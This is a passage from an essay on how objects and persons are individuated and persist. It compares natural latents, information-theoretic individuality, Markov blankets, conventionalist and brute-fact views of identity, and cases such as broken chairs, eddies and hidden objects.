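In the third case, the system and the environment contain the same information, as a well-adapted organism and its habitat partly do. In the fourth, the information is synergistic, so the measures include information that the redundancy account leaves out.

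As Krakauer and colleagues point out, A* and A never decrease when the system gets larger, so they can't locate its edge. If two flowers on different continents each carry 1,000 bits into the next day, the pair carries 2,000 bits and scores higher than either flower alone. The redundancy account instead depends on the information the flowers share, which is almost none.

Krakauer and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for size. A fixed penalty per variable isn't enough if the search considers every possible system, because if each flower's score outweighs its penalty, so does the pair's. A search that adds one neighbouring variable at a time might still stop at the edge of the first flower, where the next variable is air that retains almost nothing. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025), which applies the theory to model ecosystems, describes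 the rule that a system should predict itself better than any of its parts do, and that adding anything to the system should make its prediction worse. That rule also needs a score that can go down when variables are added.

Krakauer and colleagues leave the search procedure for future work. Trying every way to divide the variables into a system and an environment is feasible only when there are few variables. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 such divisions for n variables, or about a million for 20 variables.

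Doubrovinski adds, in a comparison labelled provisional, that the theory compares a fixed set of variables from one step to the next. If the variables are molecules, the system stops matching the flower as molecules leave it, and if they are places in the garden, it stops matching when the flower moves. These are the first two counterexamples in Wentworth's table.

### Markov blankets that move

A Markov blanket is a set of variables, b, that separates an inside, z, from an outside, s. Once b is known, the inside and the outside are independent:

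p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) · p(z | b)

This view is the mediation condition, with the boundary as the latent. But the boundary doesn't have to be redundant, so two observers may choose different boundaries, with no guarantee that they can translate between them.

Markov blankets are central to the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed to describe how things persist. Far too many things have Markov blankets for a blanket alone to pick out an object. In a grid where neighbours affect one another, every point has one. Researchers usually narrowed the choice by requiring a blanket to consist of the same elements over time, but this excludes flames and allows any stretch of unburnt fuse to count as an object.

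In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) let the blanket move and prefer whichever division gives the simplest description of the whole system. Their algorithm labels every small element at every moment as inside, boundary or environment. An element's label may change, but not directly from inside to environment. The algorithm alternates between estimating a few large-scale variables from the current labels and revising the labels to fit those variables.

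They tested the algorithm on four simulations:

- **Newton's cradle**, a row of five hanging balls. An algorithm with fixed blankets always picked an object centred on the middle ball. The new one most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on. The second most common result treated the stationary balls as a boundary between the moving balls on either side.
- **A burning fuse.** After training on 200 simulated flames, the algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. Some runs picked the burnt part of the fuse instead, but these scored worse.
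- **The Lorenz attractor**, a point that moves chaotically between two regions. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other.
- **A simulated cell.** A disordered soup of particles formed a nucleus and a membrane, which later grew structures like flagella. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and found five: the soup, the simple membrane, the complex membrane, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus.

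The fuse seems to be the closest anyone has come to Wentworth's wave test, since a flame is a wave that travels through fuel, although the algorithm uses a different criterion. The cell simulation is less encouraging for the flower problem, in which a program has to recognise the same flower before and after it blooms. When the membrane grew flagella, the algorithm gave it a new label, so it found stages of development rather than individuals that last through them. Beck and Ramstead also warn that the algorithm can't be relied on for prediction, partly because it assumes that the large-scale variables change linearly.

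### Whether the blanket is in the world or in the model

The main criticism of Markov blankets is that they are features of models rather than of the world. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) distinguish two meanings of the term. Pearl blankets, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are sets of variables in a statistical model that make other variables irrelevant to some prediction. Friston blankets are supposed to be physical boundaries, such as the one between an organism and its surroundings.

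A doctor who models a fever with three variables may get a different Pearl blanket from one who uses thirty, although the patient's body is the same. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the mathematical definition of a blanket is uncontroversial but doesn't settle where an organism or a mind ends. They also conclude that if someone adds the assumption that certain blankets are real boundaries, the answer depends mostly on that assumption, and the success of Pearl blankets in statistics is no evidence for it.

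Defenders have replied in different ways. *On Bayesian mechanics* (2023) argues that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, because in a very broad class of random systems the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the system grows. This answers the worry that blankets are rare, but makes them less useful for defining objects, since nearly everything would have one. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), by Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, rejects the sharp distinction between the two readings and describes a continuum instead. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) found a separate problem, that two published versions of the blanket condition are independent, so a system may satisfy either one without the other.

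Beck and Ramstead accept much of the criticism. They agree that having a blanket doesn't make something an object, and they say their labels are useful for prediction and have no special metaphysical status. That makes their blankets closer to Pearl's than to Friston's.

Natural latents are also parts of a model, so the same criticism would apply to anyone who claimed that a latent *is* the chair. But natural latents have a guarantee of translation, which blankets lack, and this partly answers the criticism because it means a latent is not just one modeller's choice.

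### One woman, her microbes and her twin

A human being is a good test of these accounts because the body's edges are less clear than they look. Krakauer and colleagues cite estimates of about 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes in one body. Suppose a woman also has a kidney from an unrelated donor and an identical twin in another city. Nobody has applied these methods to such a case, so the table gives inferences from the definitions.

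| Account | Gut microbes | Donor kidney | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, redundant over cells | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Rough position, redundant over parts | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Boundary with the smallest summary | Makes little difference | Included | Excluded |
| Information carried into the future | Included if they improve prediction enough | Included | Depends on the cost for size |
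| Markov blanket | Depends on the blanket | Included | Excluded by any blanket around one body |

The genome gives the oddest results. It is redundant over the woman's own cells, but it groups her with her twin and leaves out an organ she needs to live. A reader of a later essay on natural latents made the similar point that people would still treat a squirrel as one animal if its legs turned out to belong to a different species. Genetically identical cells can also come to behave differently, as *Community First Theory* (2026) reports for a population of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*.

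The rough position does better, but it also includes the woman's clothes. The boundary with the smallest summary includes the kidney because its cells, like her own, keep their arrangement from day to day. Her gut microbes mix constantly, so they are more like the centimetre of air around the flower. Krakauer and colleagues would ask whether the microbes help to predict the body's future. They probably do, since they affect digestion.

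A Markov blanket made of the skin alone puts the gut microbes inside, while one that includes the lining of the gut puts them outside. Beck and Ramstead's method would select whichever blanket gives the simpler description. Doubrovinski uses a related test, which a region passes if it keeps its own influence on the future while disturbances just outside it have almost none. A membrane that is part of the changing world can pass only if it repairs itself after being disturbed, as skin does.

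The accounts differ most over hidden details such as a person's private memory, which isn't redundant over anything other people can observe. But on Wentworth's 2020 proposal, such information makes the boundary follow the person. Her brain contains the memory on both Monday and Tuesday, so a boundary that lost track of her in between would need to include the memory in the summary.

The two accounts agree again if the observables are the states of her brain on different days, because then the memory is redundant over time, like the geometry of a chair.

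## The views that persistence rests on convention or on facts beyond the pattern

On every account so far, an object lasts because some pattern of information lasts, such as the memory a woman's brain contains on both Monday and Tuesday. Some critics think that what people care about, or how a community has decided to talk, determines which patterns count. Others think persistence is a further fact beyond the pattern, so someone else could take the woman's place on Monday night while the pattern stayed the same.

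### What an observer cares about

Pressure seems to be a natural way to summarise a gas, but it looks like a good summary only for people who already want to know the things it predicts. It doesn't help someone who cares only about the position of one particular molecule, because every molecule contributes to the pressure in the same way.

Wentworth answers that nobody could predict the molecule's later position from ordinary measurements anyway. In air, a molecule travels about 200 times its own width between collisions, so each collision multiplies an error in its position by roughly 200. An error of a billionth of its width grows to its full width after four collisions, which take less than a nanosecond. Anyone with ordinary instruments can predict only the gas's later pressure, temperature and volume, whatever they want to know.

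Wentworth accepts that natural latents depend on what an observer can perceive. For rigid objects this dependence is mild. Suppose Alice looks at a chair while Bob explores it by touch. Both can infer the chair's pose from any patch of it, but only Alice can tell its colour. By the central theorem, if Alice's model fully explains what her patches have in common, it contains Bob's concept of where the chair is, although Bob's model doesn't contain her concept of its colour.

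Goals might also limit what an agent tracks. Wentworth thinks this matters less for agents that find out late what they need, like players of a game who learn how to win only halfway through. Such agents do best if they track many things and can pick up new concepts quickly. A critic replied that some concepts serve only one goal, and doubted that anyone except a religious Jew would develop the concept of a kosher animal. Even if any intelligent agent could learn such a concept, it may never have a reason to.

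This matters more for individuals than for kinds. Wentworth expects a capable AI to track most general properties of humans, but regards the properties of a specific human as more local. A cat's genome is redundant over all its cells, but it matters only to someone likely to deal with that cat. Two minds could both fit the theory perfectly even if one had no variable for your neighbour because it had never met them.

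Artificial networks and brains often represent things in similar ways, and some researchers infer that all sufficiently capable systems converge on the same representations. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. *Umwelt* is a biologists' word for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Another critic argued in 2026 that networks form similar representations because they learn from the same human material. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras for the wavelengths that human eyes can see. A network trained only on protein folding might never form the concept of a chair.

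This weakens the evidence from neural networks, because networks with similar data might agree for reasons other than redundancy. It doesn't affect the theorem, which already assumes that two agents share their observables.

A defender of redundancy can reply that interests select among variables but don't create them. A removal firm cares about a chair's shape and a decorator about its colour, but neither interest makes the colour recoverable from every patch, and no interest could make the grain of the seat recoverable from a leg. This reply works once the observables are fixed, but people also choose the observables. In the example of the two pistons, that choice determined the latent, and nothing in the physics favoured one option over another.

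### Cars and incars

The philosopher Eli Hirsch invented the incar, an object for testing whether our way of tracking things is better than a strange one. Korman, in *Objects*, describes an incar as looking just like a car in a garage but ceasing to exist if its matter leaves the garage. According to deRosset (2019), in *What is Conservatism?*, an incar begins to exist when the tip of a car's bumper enters a garage, grows as the car drives in, shrinks as the car leaves, and ceases to exist when the last piece is outside.

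Hardly anyone believes in incars, but it isn't easy to say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) presents an argument that compares them to islands. If an island stops existing when the sea covers it, it ends because its surroundings change, just as an incar does. Someone who accepts islands but rejects incars therefore seems to be relying on habit.

An incar does have redundant variables. When the car is fully inside the garage, any piece of the incar is enough to infer its pose, but this is just the pose of the car. When the car is only halfway in, inferring where the incar ends from a piece of it also requires knowing where the garage door is. According to *mereological sums and singular terms*, the philosopher David Lewis thought that words refer more readily to things with well-demarcated boundaries. A half-parked incar also does badly by that standard,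 because its edge runs through solid metal.

The incar's only variable is whether it exists. Suppose a car spends half its time in one fixed spot in the garage and the other half at any of 1,000 equally likely places outside. Specifying its location takes 1 bit for whether it is in the garage and, when it is outside, about 10 more bits for where, which averages about 6 bits. The front and rear bumpers share all 6 bits, because either one reveals the location. Either bumper also reveals whether the incar exists, but this is only 1 of the 6 bits. Like the median of the coin flips, the incar's existence is redundant but leaves most of the correlation between the bumpers unexplained.

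The difference is larger over time. Suppose the car's scratches, dents and worn parts take a million bits to describe. The incar ends at the garage door on Monday, and on Tuesday another incar appears with the same scratches. By Wentworth's test for the flower, a boundary that stops at the garage door lets out a million bits, while one that follows the car does not. Redundancy therefore gives a reason, independent of anyone's habits, to track cars instead of incars.

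The theory gives no such reason for a car that never leaves its garage, because that car and its incar have exactly the same history. They differ only in what *would* happen if someone drove the car out, so distinguishing them requires considering interventions, as it did for Wentworth's deterministic garden.

Islands are like incars. A submerged island keeps its rocks in the same arrangement, so by the same test the hill lasts, and "island" describes it only while it stands above the water. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is likewise that a submerged island doesn't cease to exist and merely stops being an island.

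*Is There a True Metaphysics of Material Objects?* raises similar puzzles about ordinary judgments. People say that a car gets larger when a mechanic attaches bumpers, but not when someone attaches a trailer. Redundancy explains this well, because a bumper shares the car's pose, while a trailer swings on its hitch and comes off after the journey. People also say that something ceases to exist when a cow dies, but not when someone clips its hoof. This is harder to explain, because a cow that has just died keeps some of its redundant variables, such as its genome and the lengths of its bones, but loses others, such as its breathing and circulation. The theory doesn't determine which of these variables the word "cow" should track.

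### A language without cars

Hirsch's *Dividing reality* shows that a language can classify things in ways we would find absurd and still state the same facts as ours. Explaining what is wrong with such a language is difficult.

Suppose a community has one word for "incars", which exist only inside garages, and another for "outcars", which exist only outside them. When an incar disappears at the door, these people have to predict that the outcar replacing it will have the same scratches. The scratches can be read from either one, so by the central theorem, any variable that fully explains the resemblance must contain them. The community therefore has the information in our concept of a car, even without a word for it. Their language is just less convenient, because they have to apply an extra rule whenever something passes through a garage door.

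In *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, Hirsch (2005) argues that most philosophical disputes about which physical objects exist are merely verbal. In his simplest example, a woman insists that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If a whole community talked as she does, we would conclude that "cup" had a wider meaning in their language and that they were speaking the truth in it. Hirsch applies the same reasoning to philosophers who say that nothing survives the loss of a part. Because he thinks such disputes concern only words, he settles them by appeal to ordinary English.

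Most disagreements don't pass this test. If a friend insists that a ball lands much faster than it was going when someone threw it, no reasonable translation makes that true, because an experiment would change the friend's mind. Similarly, the theory of natural latents guarantees translation only between agents who make the same predictions. But as his critic Sider points out, Hirsch accepts that some predicates match real divisions in the world better than others.

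None of this proves that incars don't exist. Some philosophers hold that the world contains objects for nearly every way of dividing it, and that conventions only select the ones we notice. Others use the same conventions to argue that we have no reason to trust our judgments about objects. They say we believe in trees rather than "trogs", each made of a dog and a tree trunk, because of our biology and culture, and it would be a coincidence if these had led us to the truth. Redundancy partly answers this argument. When a dog runs off, its parts stay together and the trunk stays behind, which explains why a mind would track dogs rather than trogs. But this won't satisfy someone who thinks that whether trogs really exist is a further question.

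### What makes someone the same person

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what has to last for a person to persist. The most popular descends from John Locke, who thought that a person now is whoever did the things that person remembers doing. Thomas Reid objected that an old general may remember capturing an enemy's flag as a young officer, and the officer may have remembered stealing apples as a boy, but the general may have forgotten the apples. Locke's account then implies that the general both is and is not the same person as the boy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes the modern version, **psychological continuity**, which bases identity on connections between mental states at different times. It avoids Reid's problem by allowing overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs, desires and character. It also requires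 the continuity to be unique, because of cases in which one person divides into two.

On the **organism** view, also called animalism, you are a human animal, and you last as long as that animal's life continues. Your survival depends on biological processes such as breathing, circulation and digestion. This explains how you could once have been a fetus, and could survive in a permanent vegetative state, without the psychology of a person. In the usual objection, surgeons move your cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports memory and thought, into another body. The recipient wakes up with your memories, while your old body stays alive without them. Most people think they would be the recipient, but the organism view implies they would stay behind. *Personal Identity and the Self* notes that some defenders of the view respond by questioning whether psychology is really irrelevant to an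 organism's survival.

Derek **Parfit** thought that personal identity consists in psychological continuity but isn't what matters. Xie (2023), in *Brutal Personal Identity*, distinguishes an ethical and a metaphysical side to this claim. The ethical side is that identity isn't always what justifies your special concern for someone in the future. The metaphysical side is that in some cases, such as division, "Will that person be me?" is an empty question, because the possible answers describe the same facts in different words. Parfit thought that what matters is the psychological relations themselves, whether or not they amount to identity.

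Redundancy doesn't determine which of these accounts is right. The memories can be recovered from the person before the transplant and from the recipient afterward, while the fingerprints can be recovered from the person before the transplant and from the body left behind. Both are therefore redundant over time. The theory can be used to identify what each survivor shares with the original, but not to decide whether the word "person" applies to the survivor with the memories or the one with the fingerprints.

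### Whether a community can decide who survives

If several variables last and nothing in nature singles one out, one might conclude that we choose between them. The philosopher Peter Unger imagines a long series of brain operations, from one that changes nothing to one that replaces the whole brain. Neighbouring operations differ only slightly, so it is hard to believe that anything in the brain marks the last one a patient would definitely survive. Unger thinks our conventions determine which operation that is. Robert Nozick goes further and suggests that it depends partly on each person's conception of themselves.

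Olson (1997), in *Relativism and Persistence*, argues that making persistence depend on convention leads to a contradiction. Suppose a machine takes Jane apart atom by atom and then assembles new atoms elsewhere in exactly the same arrangement. One community, following its conventions, says that Jane has died. Another regards the machine as a way to travel and says that she hasn't. If both are right, Jane has died and hasn't died. Our way of talking doesn't cause anyone to live or die, so a relativist has to explain how both statements can be true.

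Vagueness doesn't help. If it is indeterminate whether Jane survives, then each community is only half right, and the difference in their conventions does no work. Olson considers three other explanations:

- **Jane doesn't exist.** Perhaps names like "Jane" are only a loose way of talking about particles, just as "army" may be a loose way of talking about soldiers. Suppose new soldiers gradually take the place of all the old ones under the same command. Canadians might say that the army is a new one and Americans that it is the old one, and both could be right because only the soldiers are real. But a relativist who says this about people has to deny their own existence, and explain how there can be thoughts without anyone who thinks them.
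- **Identity is relative.** Perhaps the person who leaves the machine is the same person as Jane by one community's standard and a different person by the other's. Different standards of tallness cause no trouble, but here they imply that there is no plain fact about whether Jane and the traveller are one person or two. If the traveller is asleep, there is no plain answer to whether Jane is asleep either.
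- **There were two people all along.** Perhaps one of them died in the machine and the other survived, and each community uses "Jane" for a different one. Then a vast number of people are sitting in your chair, one for every workable convention. They all have the same thoughts, so you can't tell which of them you are.

Few relativists would welcome any of these. A defender of redundancy can offer a version of the last one that assumes less. The arrangement of Jane's atoms, which includes her memories, can be recovered from her before the journey and from the traveller afterwards. Her original atoms and her uninterrupted life don't continue in the traveller. One community uses "Jane" to track the arrangement, and the other uses it to track the life. Since these are two variables rather than two thinkers, the defender doesn't have to say that two thinkers are in the same place.

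This explains how the communities can agree on all the observations and still disagree in words. But it avoids Olson's problem only if Jane is not one of the variables. Otherwise we have to ask which one she is, and there are again several candidates in the chair. If she is not a variable, though, the theory describes everything that lasts through the journey without determining whether she does.

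### Two spheres and a spinning disc

The opposite view is that persistence is a real fact that no pattern contains. A simpler case, about identity at one time, supports this view. In 1952, the philosopher Max Black imagined a universe containing only two exactly similar iron spheres. Any description that fits one sphere, including its distance from the other, fits both. If this is possible, being two things doesn't consist in having different features.

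Suppose we call the spheres Castor and Pollux. Exchanging the names would change nothing observable, so even after every possible observation, the full 1 bit of uncertainty about which sphere is Castor would remain. A defender of redundancy can point out that a real observer would break the symmetry, since one sphere would be on the observer's left. Supporters of Black's argument answer that adding an observer changes the example.

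The spinning disc is a similar argument about time. *On the Persistence of Homogeneous Matter* (Butterfield, 2004) discusses a version with two perfectly circular discs of completely uniform matter, with no atoms, marks or gaps. One disc is still and the other spins. At every moment, the same regions of both discs contain the same kind of matter in the same condition. But the matter on the left of the still disc at noon stays on the left a moment later, while the matter on the left of the spinning disc has moved. Butterfield traces modern versions to lectures by Saul Kripke and a 1980 paper by David Armstrong, and notes that Leibniz used essentially the same argument in 1698.

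The argument is usually directed against the theory that objects persist by having different temporal parts, or stages, at different times. Defenders of that theory have to explain which stages belong to the same object. An obvious rule is to follow whatever most closely resembles the original from moment to moment. In a uniform disc, every segment of the same shape resembles the original equally well, so the rule doesn't single one out. The gear in the gearbox was an easier case because an observer could average the motion of its atoms, whereas this disc has no atoms.

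Velocity seems to presuppose persistence, so we can't define persistence by saying that the matter in one disc has a velocity and the matter in the other doesn't. Velocity is the distance a single thing travels divided by the time it takes. Butterfield points out that if the thing didn't have to be the same, you could be given a speed greater than light's by measuring from where you are now to where the Sun is a moment later.

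Real discs also change shape when they spin. By a standard formula, the radius of a steel disc 20 cm across grows by about 0.7 micrometres at 3,000 turns a minute. The growth distinguishes a spinning disc from a still one, but not from one that spins equally fast in the opposite direction. Butterfield agrees that the argument doesn't need to ignore such effects. But the argument fails in general relativity, where a spinning mass drags the space and time around it in a direction that depends on the direction of the spin.

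A defender of redundancy can also reply that the spinning disc would pull a finger pressed on its rim sideways, while the still one wouldn't. The discs therefore differ in what would happen after an intervention, even if all the observations match while nobody touches them. Butterfield instead prefers to accept only stages that last for some time, which allows velocity to distinguish the discs. If velocity counts as part of an observable, any patch away from the centre reveals the rotation, so the rotation is redundantly encoded and the disc is a problem only for theories whose observables are limited to single instants.

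### Identity as a brute fact

No such repair works for the view that personal identity is a brute fact. Xie holds that being a person is a fundamental feature of reality, and that nothing further explains why someone today is the same person as someone yesterday. On this view, Sam could in principle go to sleep and a different person could wake up with his body, memories and character.

The best argument for this view is that psychological accounts are circular. You can remember only your own experiences, so memory presupposes identity and can't be what identity consists in. Supporters of psychological continuity respond by defining "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. Xie considers this artificial. If personhood comes first, it explains identity, and identity explains why your memories are yours.

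No condition on the observables could detect a fact like this. Let F be 0 if Sam wakes up and 1 if someone exactly like him does. By hypothesis, every observation is equally likely either way:

P(X1, X2 | F = 0) = P(X1, X2 | F = 1)

We therefore learn nothing about F from observing X1 and X2, so H(F | X1, X2) equals H(F). Redundancy requires H(F | X1, X2) to be zero. Adding F to a latent that already mediates would preserve mediation but increase the redundancy error. The theory therefore leaves F out, just as it leaves out the purple lines that Alice never sent to Bob. Mediation, redundancy and every other condition of this kind depend only on the probabilities of the observables, so they give the same result whatever value F has.

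Supporters of brute identity don't regard this as a refutation, because they never claimed that identity is a pattern in the observables. Xie treats memory and bodily continuity as good but fallible evidence of who someone is, like fingerprints. A theory of which concepts different minds can share isn't meant to list every fact.

Critics object that on this view nobody could know that they persist. Xie replies that knowledge requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives, and that an undetectable replacement would be extraordinary bad luck rather than a relevant alternative. This common answer to sceptics leaves a problem about evidence. Suppose you think there is one chance in a million that an exact replica with a different identity will replace Sam tonight. Tomorrow you check his face, his fingerprints and his memories. These checks rule out an ordinary impostor, but a replica would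 pass them all, so the chance is still one in a million, and nobody could ever have discovered that such replacements are rare.

No child could have learned the words "same person" by observing F, so the defender of redundancy can explain without mentioning F how people learn to use them. That is a reason to think our shared concept of a person doesn't depend on F, though it can't show that F has no value.

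## Hidden, broken and melted objects

When a chair snaps in two, all its wood is still there, but its two pieces no longer share a pose. If people recognise objects by shared variables such as pose, they should stop treating the wood as one object at about the point where those variables disappear. If identity is instead a brute fact, it could change while every observable stays the same.

### A chair in two pieces

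Describing the pose of an intact chair takes six numbers. After the chair snaps, describing it takes twelve, because each half has its own pose. Once someone has moved one half, its pose gives no information about where the other half is. But each half keeps its shape, and any piece of a half is still enough to locate the rest of that half. The break therefore turns one rigid object into two under the theory's two conditions.

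A joint is an intermediate case. If two pieces swing freely on a hinge, either piece shows where the hinge is (three numbers) and which way its axis points (two numbers), but not the angle of the other piece. Those five numbers are a natural latent over the two pieces as long as the pieces swing independently.

| Connection between the pieces | Numbers needed to describe both | Numbers that either piece reveals about both |
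|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 6 | 6 |
| Hinge | 7 | 5 |
| Ball and socket | 9 | 3 |
| None | 12 | 0 |

Most loose joints allow only a little play. Suppose a chair leg can tilt in one plane and its direction matters to the nearest degree. A detached leg could point in any of 360 directions, which is 8.5 bits of uncertainty. If the leg is still attached and has 4 degrees of play, someone who sees only the seat has 2 bits of uncertainty about the leg's direction, so the seat provides the other 6.5 bits of information. Each doubling of the play adds one bit of uncertainty. The theory therefore has no sharp line between a sound chair and a wobbly one, but there is a large jump in uncertainty when the leg comes off.

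A break also creates a new shared variable, the shape of the fracture. The two broken surfaces are nearly mirror images, so the shape of one can be inferred from the other. A restorer can match them to work out that two pieces came from the same chair. The match doesn't help locate a missing half. It is a fact about the pieces' history, which may be why people still call them "the broken chair" though they no longer move together.

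### Melting and freezing

Wentworth and Lorell call it a "phase change" when the set of variables that are natural latents changes, rather than only the variables' values. Their first example is the Ising model, a standard toy model of a magnet. It is a large square grid of tiny magnets, each of which points up or down and tends to match its neighbours.

When this tendency is weak, distant regions of the grid are independent, so the natural latent over them is empty. When it is strong, most of the magnets point the same way. Any large enough region then shows that direction, and distant regions are independent once it is known. The change is abrupt. In the exact solution for this grid, about 84% of the magnets agree at 1% below the critical temperature, while just above it they are split evenly.

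The second example is a gas that someone cools until it solidifies. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that temperature and pressure presumably stop being the natural latent, and that pose and geometry replace them. The first claim seems too strong, because you can still work out the temperature of an evenly cooled block from any patch of it. But the pose is new, because a gas has no orientation to work out from a patch.

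Melting an object destroys the redundant information about its shape. If a chair carved from ice melts into a puddle, the position of one drop reveals little about the position of another, except that both are in the puddle. Any drop still reveals what the chair was made of, but measuring how much material it contained requires the whole puddle.

Whether something has melted can depend on how long an observer waits. Pitch shatters under a hammer but flows over years, so its shape is redundant from one day to the next but not across decades. By Wentworth and Lorell's definition, a chair also undergoes a phase change when it snaps, because the separate poses of its halves replace the pose of the whole chair.

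### Eddies

An eddy behind a bridge pier can last for hours while water flows through it and its outline changes. In the 2024 dialogue *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, Wentworth argues that the two latents of a rigid object, its geometry and its trajectory, should also describe eddies, with some adjustment because eddies aren't rigid. The dialogue doesn't specify the adjustment.

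In the textbook model of an eddy, water circles a fixed centre at a speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. The model has three unknowns, two coordinates for the centre and one number for the eddy's strength. A floating leaf's velocity supplies two numbers, so one leaf isn't enough to locate the eddy, but any two are. A drifting eddy adds two more unknowns, so an observer needs three leaves. In this model, the eddy's position and strength are therefore redundant over small groups of leaves, much as a chair's unknown shape is redundant over sets of three flat images.

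The eddy's shape changes because friction spreads out its core. By a standard formula, a very thin core in still water grows to a radius of about 1 cm in 25 seconds and 12 cm in an hour. The strength of the whole eddy stays the same. An observer can calculate the later shape from the earlier one and vice versa, so the two states still share the information. In this simple case, the adjustment would replace a fixed geometry with a rule for how the geometry changes. Real rivers also stretch and merge eddies unpredictably, which makes an eddy's identity doubtful.

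Wentworth connects eddies to a larger claim, that every type of concept suited to the natural world corresponds to something human language can express, such as a noun, a verb or a short phrase. A useful type of concept in fluid mechanics that matched none of these would refute the claim. Wentworth and Lorell consider two ways the claim could be false. Human minds might lack some natural types of concept, or people might use some that they can't put into words. They think the first is unlikely because evolution would have favoured minds with useful concepts, and the second because people have long tried to describe their thoughts. This is only a plausibility argument, and they haven't tested it on a real flow.

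A reader of the dialogue imagined a language in which every noun and adjective carries a marker for how long it will probably stay true. "Redwood" would get a marker for centuries and "eddy" one for minutes. The reader thought children would soon treat the markers as fixed parts of the words, and nobody would update them when scientists discovered something changes faster than people had thought.

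### Failures that almost never happen

The theory measures errors as averages, which can hide rare failures. Suppose a chair's pose holds 60 bits, 10 for each of its six numbers, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the chair has snapped and someone has scattered the halves. A person who sees one half has 60 bits of uncertainty about the other half's pose if the chair has snapped, and none if it hasn't. The average is 0.06 bits, so the chair's pose counts as an excellent latent even though it is useless whenever the chair is broken.

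When more information is involved, even rarer failures produce large errors. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the backup of a billion-bit file contains unrelated data, the average error is 1,000 bits. As a share of the total information, this is a thousand times smaller than the error for the chair. But the inequality for approximate latents is stated in bits, and an error of 1,000 bits allows complete disagreement about the poses of 16 chairs.

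*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* uses the same arithmetic. In its counterexample, two agents disagree about whether a million-bit channel works, and each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. Multiplying a million bits by that probability gives an error of about a billionth of a bit, so both agents' latents count as almost perfectly natural despite having nothing in common.

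The result is less strange when applied to the chair. Alice thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the chair has snapped, and Bob thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it hasn't. About 10 bits of evidence, such as a quick look at the joint, could turn either person's beliefs into the other's. But the halves share 60 bits of pose under Alice's beliefs and none under Bob's.

Several readers of the essay doubted that this fragility is a flaw. One pointed out that a paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up the brain, however short it is. Another expected such jumps wherever there are phase changes, but wanted them to be rare. A third thought realistic agents would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis, along with the probability that the hypothesis is true.

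The third suggestion works well for the chair. The latent records whether the chair is intact and, only if it is, the pose. If a break leaves a splintered edge on each half, you can tell from either half whether the chair has snapped. The latent is then exactly redundant, and it mediates because the scattered halves are independent. It is therefore natural for both Alice and Bob, however likely each thinks a break is. The same remedy fails for the channel, because nobody can tell from the input alone whether the channel works. Concepts of objects should therefore be safer from the counterexample when damage shows on every part than when it is invisible.

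The essay considers other repairs, including a different measure of how close two agents' predictions are and a theory in which both agents look for latents of one true distribution. It also shows that latents constructed by resampling do somewhat better in the counterexample. The two agents still differ by about a million bits on how much their latents contain, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the channel.

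Two months later, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proved a more positive result. The motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same property. Suppose an observer's predictions are a weighted average of several distributions, such as one for markers and one for cars. If a latent is natural over the average, and small shifts in the weights don't change its errors, it is also approximately natural over each distribution.

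A reader illustrated the theorem with a trading firm that averages several models of the stock market. If "market conditions" explain how share prices are related, and still do when the firm changes how much weight each model gets, then every model must take market conditions into account. If an intern's model only generated random prices, market conditions would stop explaining the relationship as soon as that model got more weight.

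The theorem distinguishes properties that survive damage from those that don't. For the chair, the two distributions are "intact" and "snapped". The pose of the whole chair fails the test, because each extra percentage point in the chance of a break adds 0.6 bits to the redundancy error. The chair's colour passes, because any patch reveals it whether or not the chair has snapped.

However, it gives little protection in rare cases. The bound on the redundancy error within one distribution is the average error divided by that distribution's weight. With an average error of 0.06 bits and a weight of one in a thousand, the bound is 60 bits, which is all the information in the pose. Guaranteeing an error below 1 bit in a one-in-a-million case would require an average error below a millionth of a bit.

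No realistic measurement is that good. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 essay, considers a random bit and a copy that has a 1% chance of being replaced by a fresh random bit. The original and the copy still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative variable can be computed with certainty from each alone. A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calculates the best possible compromise when two observers' measurements follow bell curves. If the measurements are almost perfectly correlated, at least one of the two errors is about 0.2 bits or more for any latent. These methods provably can't handle the remaining hard case, distributions like the ones in the tiny mixtures counterexample.

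Two people can therefore agree almost perfectly about intact chairs but still disagree about what to call the pieces of a broken one. They would rarely notice, because they rarely encounter the cases in which their concepts differ.

### Out of sight

A hidden object is still in one piece, but an observer can't tell where it is from the current view. If a ball rolls behind a screen 20 cm wide, an observer who needs to know its position to the nearest centimetre has up to log₂(20), or 4.3 bits, of uncertainty. The ball's position is redundantly encoded only if the ball moves predictably and the observables include what the observer saw earlier, so the observer needs memory to keep the concept of the ball.

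Psychologists disagree about when infants begin to do this. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes the conflicting evidence. Renée Baillargeon found that infants as young as 3.5 months looked longer when a drawbridge seemed to swing through a hidden object. But 9-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often keep searching there after watching someone hide it in another.

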